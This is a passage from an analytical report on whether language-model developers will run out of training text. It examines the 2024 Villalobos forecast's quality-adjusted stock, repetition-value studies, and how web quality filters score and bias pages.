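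The definition also compares only datasets of similar size, but a developer who is running out of text has to choose between a small dataset of excellent pages and a much larger one of mediocre pages. The developer may know which pages are better and still not know how many of the worse ones to include.

### What curated sources still add

Web text can match The Pile on average without being able to replace every book or paper. The Falcon team warned that their tests covered only natural language, that web pages would probably be a poor source for learning to program, and that highly technical tasks might need specialized text. They also tested the models on short passages, so they could have missed it if books teach a model to connect ideas many pages apart, as they may. Falcon's training text was 84% web pages and 16% curated text, including books, conversations, code and technical writing.

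*DataComp-LM* measured what curated text adds to web datasets of different quality. It compared 1-billion-parameter models trained on web pages alone with models trained on a mixture of 67% web pages and 33% text from Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, arXiv and the code site GitHub.

| Web dataset | Score with web pages only | Score with one third curated text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 | +2.2 |
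| RedPajama's web pages | 24.0 | 25.7 | +1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 | +1.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline, their own filtered dataset | 31.1 | 29.9 | −1.2 |

Curated text helped less as the quality of the web pages improved, and adding it to the best pages made the models worse. It still improved results with RefinedWeb, although the Falcon team had found no significant gain from adding one category at a time. The results may differ because a blend of five sources works better than any one of them, or because the tests were different. Either way, the benefit of a curated source depends on the web text it displaces. *DataComp-LM* nevertheless added separate collections of code and mathematics for its final model, because models trained on its web pages alone were weak at both.

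Developers of open models have since kept using curated text, though in varying amounts. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a model whose main training text was about 95% web pages. The developers added more papers, encyclopedia articles, books and Stack Exchange answers in a shorter stage near the end of training. Its successor, Olmo 3, used more curated text from the start. Its main mixture was 76.1% Common Crawl and 13.6% scientific PDFs, according to *Dolma 3*, a web page about its training data. These recipes show what developers found worthwhile, but they don't isolate the effect of the papers.

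PDFs also make it harder to separate web text from curated text. *FinePDFs*, a report from Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, notes that PDFs make up only about 0.6% of Common Crawl's files but argues that they are worth the effort of extracting because they are dense in information. The resulting dataset contains about 3 trillion tokens from 475 million documents in 1,733 languages, according to the technology site InfoQ (Krzaczyński, 2025). That is more than twice the 2022 estimate for all English scientific papers. Many PDFs are carefully edited reports, manuals or papers, but the format doesn't guarantee careful editing.

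Curated text can thus remain valuable without tightly limiting the size of a dataset. With the same 5 trillion curated tokens as before, a developer who wants Falcon's curated share of 16% could build a dataset of about 31 trillion tokens. The limit would be 21 trillion at 24%, the share of Olmo 3's mixture that didn't come from Common Crawl, and about 100 trillion at OLMo 2's 5%. Nobody has shown that a good model requires any of these shares. The limit may still be real for particular skills, since a developer who needs more advanced mathematics can't replace it with pages on other subjects.

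### Two forecasts at one address

Villalobos and colleagues posted their 2024 paper on arXiv as a new version of their 2022 one, so both have the same arXiv number and an ordinary link opens the later version. Readers who follow older citations may therefore find a different definition of usable text from the one cited. The 2022 version gives separate exhaustion dates for high-quality and low-quality text, while the 2024 version uses a single stock of public text and projects that the largest datasets will match it in size between 2026 and 2032.

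In their RefinedWeb paper, Penedo and colleagues cite the 2022 paper by Villalobos and colleagues under its old title. A reader who looks up the reference by its arXiv number now finds a forecast that Epoch AI revised partly because of RefinedWeb. Hugging Face still lists the paper under its 2022 title and abstract, while the 2024 conference proceedings have a separate entry for the new version. The 2022 summary by Villalobos and colleagues also remains on Epoch AI's website at its own address, with the original dates. A citation is therefore clear only if it gives the year or version as well as the arXiv number.

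## How the 2024 forecast computes a single quality-adjusted stock

In their 2024 forecast, Villalobos and colleagues estimate how much text the indexed web holds, multiply it by the share that is good enough for training, and multiply again to allow for training on the same text more than once:

$$\text{effective stock} = \frac{\text{pages} \times \text{bytes per page}}{\text{bytes per token}} \times \text{usable share} \times \text{repetition factor}$$

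A byte is a unit of computer storage that holds one letter of English text.

| Input or result | Middle value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 250 billion | 100 to 1,200 billion |
| Plain text per page | 7,000 bytes | 6,100 to 8,200 |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| Raw stock | 510 trillion tokens | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Usable share | about 20% | 10% to 40% |
| Repetition factor | about 3 | 2 to 5 |
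| Effective stock | 300 trillion tokens | 100 to 1,000 trillion |

The ranges in the first five rows are 95% intervals, and the range for the effective stock is a 90% interval. Villalobos and colleagues give only the endpoints for the usable share and the repetition factor, so the middle values shown for those two are geometric means of the endpoints. Geometric means fit their assumption that each input is as likely to be twice the middle value as half of it.

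### 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web

Villalobos and colleagues inferred the number of pages in Google's index from search results. For example, if a word appears on 1% of all web pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it, the index should contain about 250 billion pages. They used 100 words, ranging from common to rare, and took each word's frequency from RefinedWeb. The estimates varied widely from word to word, with a median of 250 billion pages. The result counts came from Google's search API. Google's ordinary search page reports about half as many results for the same words, so using it would have roughly halved the estimate.

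For the length of a page, they used Common Crawl. The average page held about 6,100 bytes of plain text in 2013 and 8,200 in 2021. Multiplying the middle values gives

$$\frac{250 \text{ billion} \times 7{,}000}{4} \approx 440 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

The published figure is higher because Villalobos and colleagues drew each input at random from its range many times and took the median of the results. The difference probably comes from the range for bytes per token, which extends proportionally much further below 4 than above it. For Common Crawl alone, the same multiplication gives about 130 trillion tokens from 75 billion distinct addresses, which matches the forecasters' estimate.

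The page count also depends on how much of the web is in English. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, but one observatory that tracks languages on the internet estimates the share for the whole web at about 20%. If the lower figure is right, the stock could be as much as 2.25 times larger.

Villalobos and colleagues made a second estimate from the number of internet users and how much they write. It came to 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including pages that search engines can't reach. Because it covers much more than the indexed web, it serves only as an upper limit.

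The calculation has no term for duplicates, although the usable share in the next step is defined as a share of deduplicated text. If half of the text in the index were copies, the effective stock should be half as large. Google may already leave many copies out of its index, but the forecasters don't estimate how many remain.

### Where the 10% to 40% comes from

Villalobos and colleagues say they are 95% certain that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without significantly harming their models. They cite two studies, the first of which is the RefinedWeb paper. They report that its filtering removed about 30% of the text. That would leave 70%, far above their range, and they don't explain the gap.

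The second is an experiment that Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe in *When Less is More*. They began with pages from Common Crawl's May 2022 crawl, after hand-written rules and automatic filters had removed repetitive pages, pages full of special characters and toxic text. They wanted to know whether they could discard more of what was left. They cut the text into passages of 2,048 tokens and scored every passage in three ways:

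- Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the passage. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time.
- A score called EL2N also measures prediction error, but uses a model at an early stage of training.
- The memorization score is the fraction of 32 tokens that a model reproduces exactly after reading the 32 tokens before them.

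For each score, Marion and colleagues kept 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the passages, taken from the bottom, middle or top of the ranking, and trained a new model with 124 million parameters on each subset. They compared these models with one trained on all the passages and with others trained on random subsets.

The best method was to calculate each passage's perplexity with a 52-billion-parameter model and keep the middle half, dropping the most and least predictable quarters. A model trained on that half had 0.97% lower perplexity on new text than one trained on everything. Keeping only the middle 30% lowered perplexity by 0.80%. Selecting passages by either of the other two scores never beat training on the full dataset.

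Marion and colleagues took a random 20% sample of a Common Crawl snapshot because they had to train a new model for every variant and couldn't do that with the whole snapshot. They got their best dataset by using the perplexity score to remove half of the sample. Villalobos and colleagues describe this dataset as 10% of the original because they misread the 20% as the share of Common Crawl left after ordinary filters. The 80% outside the sample was just as good, so the result supports keeping half of the text that has passed ordinary filters and provides no basis for a lower limit of 10%.

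Marion and colleagues also do not say how much text the ordinary filters had removed. Their sample contained 7.6 billion tokens, which implies a full snapshot of about 38 billion. At the forecasters' rates, a monthly crawl of 2 billion pages would hold about 3.5 trillion tokens, so the sample probably came from a pool already much smaller than the raw crawl.

If RefinedWeb's filters keep 70% of deduplicated text, as Villalobos and colleagues report, and a developer then discards half of this using perplexity, 35% would be usable. If the developer stopped after the first step, 70% would be usable. These shares would give the web between 180 and 360 trillion usable tokens before any allowance for repetition, compared with 51 to 204 trillion using the published range. The higher figures aren't necessarily better, because the evidence for them is as thin as the evidence for the published range.

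### What two small studies can support

Marion and colleagues' result is hard to use for setting a threshold, mainly because perplexity changed by less than 1% whether they kept 30%, 50% or 100% of the passages. If "usable" means that training on the text doesn't significantly harm a model, all of their prefiltered text was usable. Villalobos and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the forecast that selecting data this way tends to bring modest gains, and give this as a reason not to expect data selection to overcome a shortage.

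The best share also depended on the scoring model. It was 50% with the 52-billion-parameter model, but 70% with small models trained on Wikipedia or Common Crawl. When Marion and colleagues repeated the experiment by training 1.5-billion-parameter models, even removing passages at random sometimes gave slightly better results than using all of them. Selection by perplexity still did better than random selection, but part of its improvement over the full dataset evidently had nothing to do with quality.

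Marion and colleagues trained all their 124-million-parameter models on 33 billion tokens, however much text they had removed from the dataset. The models therefore made about 4.4 passes through the full dataset but almost 9 through half of it. The experiment compared a larger dataset with a smaller one that the model saw more often. This comparison is useful to a developer who is short of text, but it doesn't show whether the discarded half would have helped as additional training text.

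Which method and share work best also depends on the test. Marion and colleagues mainly measured how well the models predicted other passages from the same filtered crawl. When they trained the models further on six language tasks, no single method or share was best on all of them.

Another experiment from the same year gives some support to a share within the forecasters' range. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) used a model trained on Wikipedia to score text from C4 and kept the quarter with the lowest perplexity. They trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on almost two passes through this text, and these models did better on 19 language tasks than models trained on unselected text. But C4 had already been filtered once, and they kept the most predictable text, which Marion and colleagues had found to be the worst choice. The two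 groups used different scoring models and different tests, so both results may be right.

A 95% range should reflect how much the usable share varies with the filter, the starting pool and the size of the model. Two studies are too few to establish that variation, especially when one was misread and both used models that were tiny by the forecast's standards. Marion and colleagues' small models each processed about a ten-thousandth of the forecast's 300 trillion tokens. The range of 10% to 40% is better understood as the forecasters' judgment. It could still be roughly right, but measuring how much text actual filters keep would test it better.

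### The value of a repeated token

Villalobos and colleagues took the repetition factor from the main experiments of Muennighoff and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models on parts of C4, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. The largest had almost 9 billion parameters. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times had only 0.5% higher error on new text than a model of the same size trained on 178 billion tokens once.

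To generalize from such results, Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each pass through a text is worth a fixed fraction less than the pass before. If a model trains on U unique tokens and then repeats them R times, so that it completes R + 1 epochs, the training is worth as much as one pass through D′ tokens of fresh text:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

The constant R* determines how quickly repetition loses its value. Their best estimate for it was 15.4, which means that each pass is worth about 6% less than the previous one. Four epochs are three repetitions, so with 100 billion unique tokens the formula gives

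$$D' = 100 + 100 \times 15.4 \times \left(1 - e^{-3/15.4}\right) \approx 370 \text{ billion}$$

After four epochs on a dataset of 100 billion tokens, the model has processed 400 billion tokens and learned about as much as it would have from 370 billion fresh ones. After 16 epochs, it has processed 1.6 trillion tokens, equivalent to about 1.06 trillion fresh ones. However many times the dataset is repeated, the equivalent can't exceed 1.64 trillion, or 16.4 times the original dataset.

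Villalobos and colleagues, citing this work, report that repetition can multiply the value of a dataset by at most 3 to 15. They don't explain how they got these numbers. The 15 is probably the constant of 15.4, and the 3 may be the 2.9 that Muennighoff and colleagues got from a simpler version of their formula that fitted the results less well. Since the first pass through the data also counts, the corresponding limits would be 3.9 and 16.4.

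A factor of 15 would take about 38 epochs. Villalobos and colleagues considered this too inefficient to be realistic, since developers usually trained for one to four epochs, and reduced the upper end to 5. By the formula, a factor of 5 takes between five and six epochs, which is still slightly more repetition than was usual. The lower end is 3 in the paper and 2 in the summary on Epoch AI's website.

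### Newer evidence on repetition

Muennighoff and colleagues knew that too much repetition could make a model worse. Their formula can't represent this, because in it repeated tokens lose value but never do harm. They also left out some of the runs in which extra epochs had raised the error. Three studies from 2026 examine more closely where the formula fails.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, treat repeated tokens as fully equal to fresh ones and then subtract from their benefit by adding a penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model learns the peculiarities of its training text instead of patterns that apply elsewhere. The simplest version of their equation is

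$$\text{error} = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(U(1+R)\right)^{\beta}} + P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U}$$

The first three terms have the same form as the Chinchilla equation, with N for the number of parameters. The last term is the penalty, which grows with the number of repetitions and with the model's size relative to its unique text. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters. Their equation fitted these models much better than the older formula, and it also did better on the runs that Muennighoff and colleagues published. Much stronger weight decay, a common technique that keeps parameters small during training, reduced the penalty by about 70%. How much repetition harms a model therefore depends partly on the training method.

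Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, keep the older formula but let R* vary. In their experiments, R* fell as models got larger and as fresh text per parameter increased. Their fitted equation puts R* at about 4 for a model with 600 million parameters and 20 unique tokens per parameter. At the same ratio, R* would be about 2 for 3 billion parameters and 0.6 for 70 billion. With 70 billion parameters, repetition could make a dataset worth at most 1.6 times its original size, which is below the forecast's range. But the largest model Qin and colleagues trained had 600 million parameters, and the exponents in their equation are quite uncertain.

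Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, question this kind of inference. They point out that where the error falls slowly with more data, a tiny mistake in a fitted curve leads to a large mistake in the value assigned to repeated tokens. They compared each repeated run directly with models of the same size trained once on fresh text. A second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. With up to 20 training tokens per parameter, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after about four or five epochs; with 300, this took about ten. For a given number of tokens per parameter, model size made little difference, although the main comparisons only went up to 361 million parameters.

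These measurements allow a rough check on the repetition factor. If a model trains for five epochs and the four repeated ones are worth half as much as fresh text, the dataset is worth three times as much fresh text. The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues gives 4.5 for five epochs. A factor of 3 is near the middle of the forecast's range of 2 to 5, so its central assumption holds up fairly well for a compute-optimal model. A factor of 5 looks too optimistic, except for models that train on far more text per parameter.

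A compute-optimal model trained on the forecast's 400 trillion tokens would have about 20 trillion parameters, more than 2,000 times as many as the largest model in any of these repetition experiments. At that scale, the effective stock depends heavily on how model size affects R*, which the studies disagree about. If the decline in R* that Qin and colleagues found continues, repetition would add almost nothing, and the effective stock would be close to the usable stock of about 100 trillion tokens. If model size matters as little as Chai and Xiong found, the effective stock would still be about 300 trillion.

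### From 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion

On Epoch AI's website, Villalobos and colleagues attribute the revision to a fivefold increase from filtered web pages and a further factor of 2 to 5 from repetition. Multiplying the 2022 figure of 10 trillion tokens by these factors gives 100 to 250 trillion, less than the 300 trillion they announce on the same page.

The figures in the paper lead to a different explanation.

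| Stock (trillion tokens) | Website's explanation | Paper's figures |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text in 2022 | 10 | 10 |
| With filtered web pages | 50 | 51 to 204, middle about 100 |
| With repetition by a factor of 2 to 5 | 100 to 250 | 100 to 1,020, middle about 320 |

In the paper, the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens, and 10% to 40% of this is 51 to 204 trillion. The fivefold increase on the website therefore matches only the bottom of the range, while the middle corresponds to an increase of about tenfold. A repetition factor of about 3 then gives 320 trillion tokens, close to the published result. The paper's other figure, about 400 trillion, is the stock in the year the text runs out, after several more years of growth.

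Using the middle values, the stock became about 30 times larger, with a factor of 10 from filtered web pages and a factor of 3 from repetition. Filtered web pages account for about two thirds of the increase on a logarithmic scale, and for most of the delay in the projected exhaustion date. Villalobos and colleagues assume that the largest datasets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and, in the simpler of their two projections, that they grow 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a stock ten times larger lasts about 2.6 years longer, and a further factor of 3 adds about 1.3 years. The total is almost exactly the four years between the two forecasts.

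The second projection is based on expected computing power, and its growth slows after about 2030. Weighting the two projections equally gives a median exhaustion date of 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. The date comes earlier if developers train smaller models on more text than the compute-optimal rule recommends, which makes the models cheaper to use.

Part of the tenfold increase comes from a larger estimate of the web, which Villalobos and colleagues revised along with their definition of quality. In 2022, they put the indexed web at between 10 trillion and 1,000 trillion words. The geometric mean of this range is about 125 trillion tokens, a quarter of the 2024 figure. Applying the new usable share of 20% to that older count would have given 25 trillion tokens of usable text, 2.5 times their original estimate of high-quality text. The remaining factor of 4 came from counting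 more pages. This split is very approximate because the 2022 range was so wide, but it suggests that the new definition of quality may explain less of the revision than either publication implies.

The number of pages is also the main source of uncertainty in the final result. If the errors in the inputs are independent, the raw stock contributes about three quarters of the variance in the effective stock, measured on a logarithmic scale. The usable share contributes less than a fifth and the repetition factor less than a tenth. These figures assume that the published range for the usable share is correct. If the true range were 5% to 70%, the quality threshold would contribute almost as much uncertainty as the size of the web.

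## What a quality score measures

The 2024 forecast assumes that developers can use 10% to 40% of web text. To select that share, they have to rank billions of pages by quality. They can't read every page, or train a model on each one to see whether it helps, so they rely on automatic scores. Each of the four main kinds of score rewards a different trait: tidy formatting, wording like Wikipedia's, resemblance to a chosen set of examples, or usefulness in a classroom.

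An invented page shows how much the choice matters. On a forum for owners of old sewing machines, somebody writes that the motor runs but the needle hasn't moved since they wound a bobbin. After a few guesses and jokes, another member correctly explains that loosening the knob in the middle of the handwheel to wind a bobbin disconnects the needle, and that tightening it will fix the problem. The page's eight posts contain 12 lines of writing, but each post also has a username, a date and a "Quote" button on separate lines, so the page has 36 lines in total.

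### Four scores for one page

The simplest scores are hand-written rules. To build FineWeb, a large web dataset, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024) measured more than 50 statistics on two versions of an old crawl, one visibly worse than the other. They turned values that were more common in the worse version into 16 candidate rules, then trained models to see which helped. The three rules they kept remove a page if at most 12% of its lines end with punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

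Suppose nine of the sewing thread's 36 lines (25%) end with punctuation, and repeated names and buttons make up 6% of its characters. The thread passes the first two rules, but the third removes it because 26 lines (72%) are short, counting the names, dates, buttons and two very short replies. If the program that extracts text from web pages had left out the names, dates and buttons, only two of 12 lines would be short and the page would pass. An older rule, from C4, deletes every line without a final punctuation mark, so it would delete the repair instruction if it lacked a full stop but keep the punctuated small talk around it.

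The second kind of score comes from Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, who added a step to their processing of Common Crawl that selects pages close to Wikipedia. The score is the page's perplexity under a simple language model trained on Wikipedia. If the page has n tokens and the model gives token i a probability of p_i, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

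Low perplexity means that a page's wording resembles that of a Wikipedia article. Slang, jokes and spelling mistakes raise it. In a thread of 200 tokens, replacing a word that has a probability of one in a hundred with a misspelling that has a probability of one in a million raises perplexity by 4.7%. Ten such misspellings raise it by 58%. Wrongly writing "loosen" for "tighten" would raise it by only 0.35% if the model gave "loosen" half the probability of "tighten". Perplexity is therefore very sensitive to spelling but barely affected by whether the advice works.

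The third kind, a classifier, compares pages with a reference set. Gururangan and colleagues trained their copy of the GPT-3 filter on 240 million words each of trusted text and random web pages, and it told the two apart with 91.7% accuracy. A page's score is the estimated probability that it belongs with the trusted text. Among 10,000 opinion pieces from school newspapers, those with first- or second-person pronouns scored about 5 points lower out of 100, other things equal, and each doubling of length added 9 points. A short thread full of "I" and "you" would therefore probably score low.

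The sewing thread might score higher with the reference set in *DataComp-LM*, which came partly from a Reddit question forum, because the thread is also a question followed by an explanation. *DataComp-LM* compared scoring methods, and a classifier of this type produced the best models, ahead of perplexity and several others.

The fourth kind uses a language model's ratings. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 rate the educational value of 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. They trained a much smaller program to imitate the ratings, applied it to all of FineWeb, rounded the results and kept pages with at least 3 points as a new dataset, FineWeb-Edu. The instructions to Llama 3 refer to teaching in "primary school to grade school" and award points one at a time. A page gets the first point for some basic information on an educational topic, and can get the second even if it is disorganized. The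 third requires key concepts from a school curriculum. The thread about a loose sewing machine knob has none, so it would probably get one or two points and be left out.

Educational filtering raises some test scores. Of two models with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 350 billion tokens, the one trained on FineWeb-Edu answered 37% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and the one trained on FineWeb answered 33%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, they scored 57% and 46%. But the FineWeb model was better at predicting text from Reddit and Twitter, while the FineWeb-Edu model was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code. FineWeb-Edu also has relatively more pages about education and history and fewer about business, entertainment and travel.

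Style alone can change an educational score. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model reword 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact and add none. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. A chatty review of a cup of chocolate and rose tea went from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3 and would get it into FineWeb-Edu. Across three educational classifiers, between 5% and just over 7% of pages rose from 2 or below to the usual threshold of 3.

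Some of these pages may have become clearer and therefore more useful for training, but Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz didn't test this. They asked people to rate 100 pages by the same instructions, and these ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1's. The researchers chose pages whose scores had changed most after rewording, so the typical gap may be smaller.

Developers still use this approach. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German model whose makers scored their training text from 0 to 5 in the same way. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) replaces the single number with separate ratings for factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure, and keeps pages that are above the median on all three. An eighth of the pages would pass if the ratings were independent, and half would pass if they always agreed. The accuracy rating is at least meant to reward a correct repair instruction,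 but the researchers applied it to a version of FineWeb-Edu, from which the earlier filter would already have removed the sewing thread.

### Whose writing gets through

Because these scores depend on style and subject, they also depend on who is writing. Gururangan and colleagues applied their copy of the GPT-3 filter to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas, scored higher. They estimated that a newspaper in an entirely urban county where 60% of adults have degrees would score about 11 points higher than one in an entirely rural county where 20% have degrees and homes cost a quarter as much.

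That gap is substantial, but location, wealth, education and the type of school together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had larger effects. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points above pieces about food. Gururangan and colleagues also scored 12,100 essays from an English exam for foreign learners, and the examiners' marks correlated at only 0.12 with the filter's scores. The exam question mattered far more. Essays about advertising scored some 70 points above essays about traveling in a group, probably because the travel question invited personal stories.

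*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 newer filters on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. Thirteen were more likely to remove it than to remove the English associated with white Americans. African American Language made up about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, so the educational filter reduced its share roughly thirtyfold.

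The size of this drop is uncertain because Deas and colleagues identified the documents with a program developed on tweets. When native speakers checked a sample from C4, they found features of African American Language in fewer than half of the texts, and many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Some of what the filters removed was therefore junk. Two of the three filters that didn't disfavor African American Language used Wikipedia as an example of good text, so a formal reference set doesn't always produce this bias. Filters for offensive language have a similar problem. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) found that human readers would keep 88.5% of the sentences that such filters flagged.

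### Filtering too hard

Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, found that a stricter quality threshold can make a model worse even when the amount of training text stays the same. He used a classifier that compared Common Crawl pages with pages linked from Reddit, and set it to discard 41%, 64%, 76%, 83%, 88% or 93% of documents. At each setting, he filtered enough of Common Crawl to keep 40 gigabytes, then trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on that text. As the threshold got stricter, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose and then fell. If the score measured quality perfectly, accuracy should not have fallen, because every model had the same amount of text.

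Gao's explanation is Goodhart's law: a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. Pages that resemble those linked from Reddit are better on average than random pages, but a very strict filter increasingly selects pages that share only superficial features with the Reddit-linked ones and aren't good.

Scoring errors alone can't explain why the models got worse. Suppose that a page's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with the same variance. A stricter threshold then selects pages with larger errors but also better pages, so average quality still rises, at half the rate of the average score. For the models to get worse, the filter must also have removed something useful for training.

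Gao suspected that the filter was discarding kinds of writing that Reddit users seldom link to. The share of remaining pages that resembled self-published books held steady until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then fell sharply. The share resembling abstracts of medical papers started to fall earlier. Accuracy on tests about novels and medical research also fell, but the drop on novels came only after the filter had discarded another 20% or so of documents. That delay makes the link between the missing pages and lower accuracy suggestive at best, though it fits the 2024 forecast's definition of quality as a property of a whole dataset. The best filter setting also differed from task to task, and Gao didn't expect the exact thresholds to carry over to other classifiers or datasets.

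### Why classifiers raise test scores

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026; first version October 2025, titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*) tested the common assumption among developers that a classifier works by finding web pages that resemble its reference set. They used five reference sets, including OpenOrca, a collection of model-written answers; a set of mathematical web pages; and the questions of ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science test. For each set, they trained a classifier to distinguish its documents from those in RedPajama-V2, a large web dataset, and kept only the highest-scoring share of the web pages. They then trained 350-million-parameter models on the remaining text, always keeping enough that none had to be repeated during training.

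Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as the filter kept a smaller share of the text, although the mathematical reference set gave worse results at the strictest setting. If the filter worked by imitating the reference set, the models should also have become better at predicting text from that set. With four of the five sets, prediction error fell at first and then rose again. Some models trained on strictly filtered text predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered web. Both measures kept improving only when ARC-Easy was itself the reference set.

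The cause lies in what a classifier computes. If a kind of document has frequency h in the reference set and w on the web, an ideal classifier gives it the score

$$s = \frac{h}{h + w}$$

Suppose that brief, general answers make up 10% of the reference set and 5% of the web, while worked scientific explanations make up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web. The brief answers score 0.67 and the explanations 0.91. A strict filter keeps the explanations and drops the brief answers, even though the brief answers are ten times as common in the reference set. The filtered data then contains little of the most typical reference text, so a model trained on it predicts that text poorly.

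To check this, Nait Saada and colleagues divided one reference set, KnowledgePile, into tenths by score. With stricter filtering, the models got steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring tenth and much worse at predicting the lowest. The highest-scoring documents were also the most similar to the questions in ARC-Easy. In effect, the classifier filters its own reference set, discarding the part that looks like ordinary web text and keeping a part that happens to suit the tests. A different method that imitates the whole reference set gave lower prediction error on OpenOrca but also lower test scores.

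Nait Saada and colleagues also found that a model trained on filtered text can outperform one trained on the reference set used to filter it. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web, then trained a second classifier with that 20% as its reference set to select the top 1%. A model trained on the 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, against 50.1% for one trained on the 20%. They conclude that developers might do better to filter than to pay for more high-quality text. But the result mostly confirms that a stricter filter raised scores on this kind of test. It doesn't show that web pages are better training data than books or papers, because the "high-quality" set was a filtered fifth of the web.

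In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether the scores rank text consistently. They reasoned that a model trained on the cleaner of two datasets should predict even the dirtier text better than a model trained on the dirtier text. This was mostly true when they created dirty text by shuffling the words in some documents, but not for web pages sorted by a classifier. Models trained on pages with middling scores predicted both the bottom 30% and the top 5% of pages better than models trained on those groups did, perhaps because the middle is more varied.

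Some of the ordering was accidental. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, so its classifier gave short pages higher scores. Gururangan and colleagues found that the GPT-3 filter gave higher scores to longer pages.

Nait Saada and colleagues also varied model size and training length to see how the best share of text to keep changes with computing power. Their appendix is titled "Optimal thresholds vary with compute," and the best share did vary, but with "no clear trend" once they allowed for noise. This is weak evidence either way, because the models were small and never had to repeat text, which is the main drawback of a strict threshold for a developer who is running out of text.

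### An exchange rate for poor text

All of these scores rank pages, but none gives the value of a low-ranked page. If a forecaster knew that five poor tokens were worth one good one, the forecast could count poor text at a fifth of its volume instead of excluding it. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, propose a formula that could in principle supply such a rate. They add a quality variable Q, between 0 and 1, to the Chinchilla equation:

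$$\text{error} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta} Q^{\gamma}} + E$$

As before, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Solving for equal error shows that D tokens of quality Q are worth

$$D \times Q^{\gamma/\beta}$$

tokens of perfect quality. The exchange rate depends on the ratio of the two exponents.

Subramanyam and colleagues produced text of known quality by taking C4, which they treated as perfect, and replacing half of the tokens in some documents with random ones. Q is the share of documents they left unchanged. They trained a small language model on 0.1, 1 and 10 billion tokens, with Q between 0.5 and 1, and estimated both β and γ at about 0.40. The ratio γ/β is therefore about 1, so a dataset with half its documents corrupted is worth about as much as a clean dataset half its size. They write that the value of data falls more slowly than its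 quality because γ is less than one, but the rate depends on γ/β. Their claim does hold for a second experiment, on translation, where the ratio is about 0.7 and a half-corrupted dataset keeps 62% of its value.

Their measurements also suggest that the rate changes with the size of the dataset.

| Training tokens | Error, clean text | Error, half of documents corrupted | Value relative to clean text |
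|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 4.40 | 4.70 | 50% |
| 1 billion | 3.82 | 3.95 | 49% |
| 10 billion | 3.58 | 3.67 | 34% |

The last column compares each corrupted result with a Chinchilla-type curve drawn through the three clean ones. At 10 billion tokens, corruption raised the error by about 0.09, while the fitted formula predicts 0.05. One small model and three dataset sizes can't establish a trend, but a forecast would have to extend the rate to datasets more than ten thousand times larger, where even a slow decline would matter a lot.

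Applying the formula to real web pages is harder still, because nobody knows their Q. Subramanyam and colleagues suggest taking a weighted sum of measurable defects, Δ, and setting Q = e^(−Δ). The weights are largely a matter of judgment. Doubling them all would turn a Q of 0.7 into 0.49 for the same text, and γ would have to halve to compensate. A value of γ estimated from scrambled documents therefore can't be combined with, say, FineWeb-Edu scores.

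Scrambled text is also a poor stand-in for most of what filters discard. The sewing thread contains no random tokens, and a page of fluent advertising may contain none. Nait Saada and colleagues found a mostly consistent order from clean to dirty for shuffled documents but not for classifier scores, so a single Q may not describe real web pages at all. To get a usable exchange rate, researchers would have to train models on pages from each band of a particular score, at several dataset sizes, and measure how much clean text each band replaces.

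## How much of the web survives filtering

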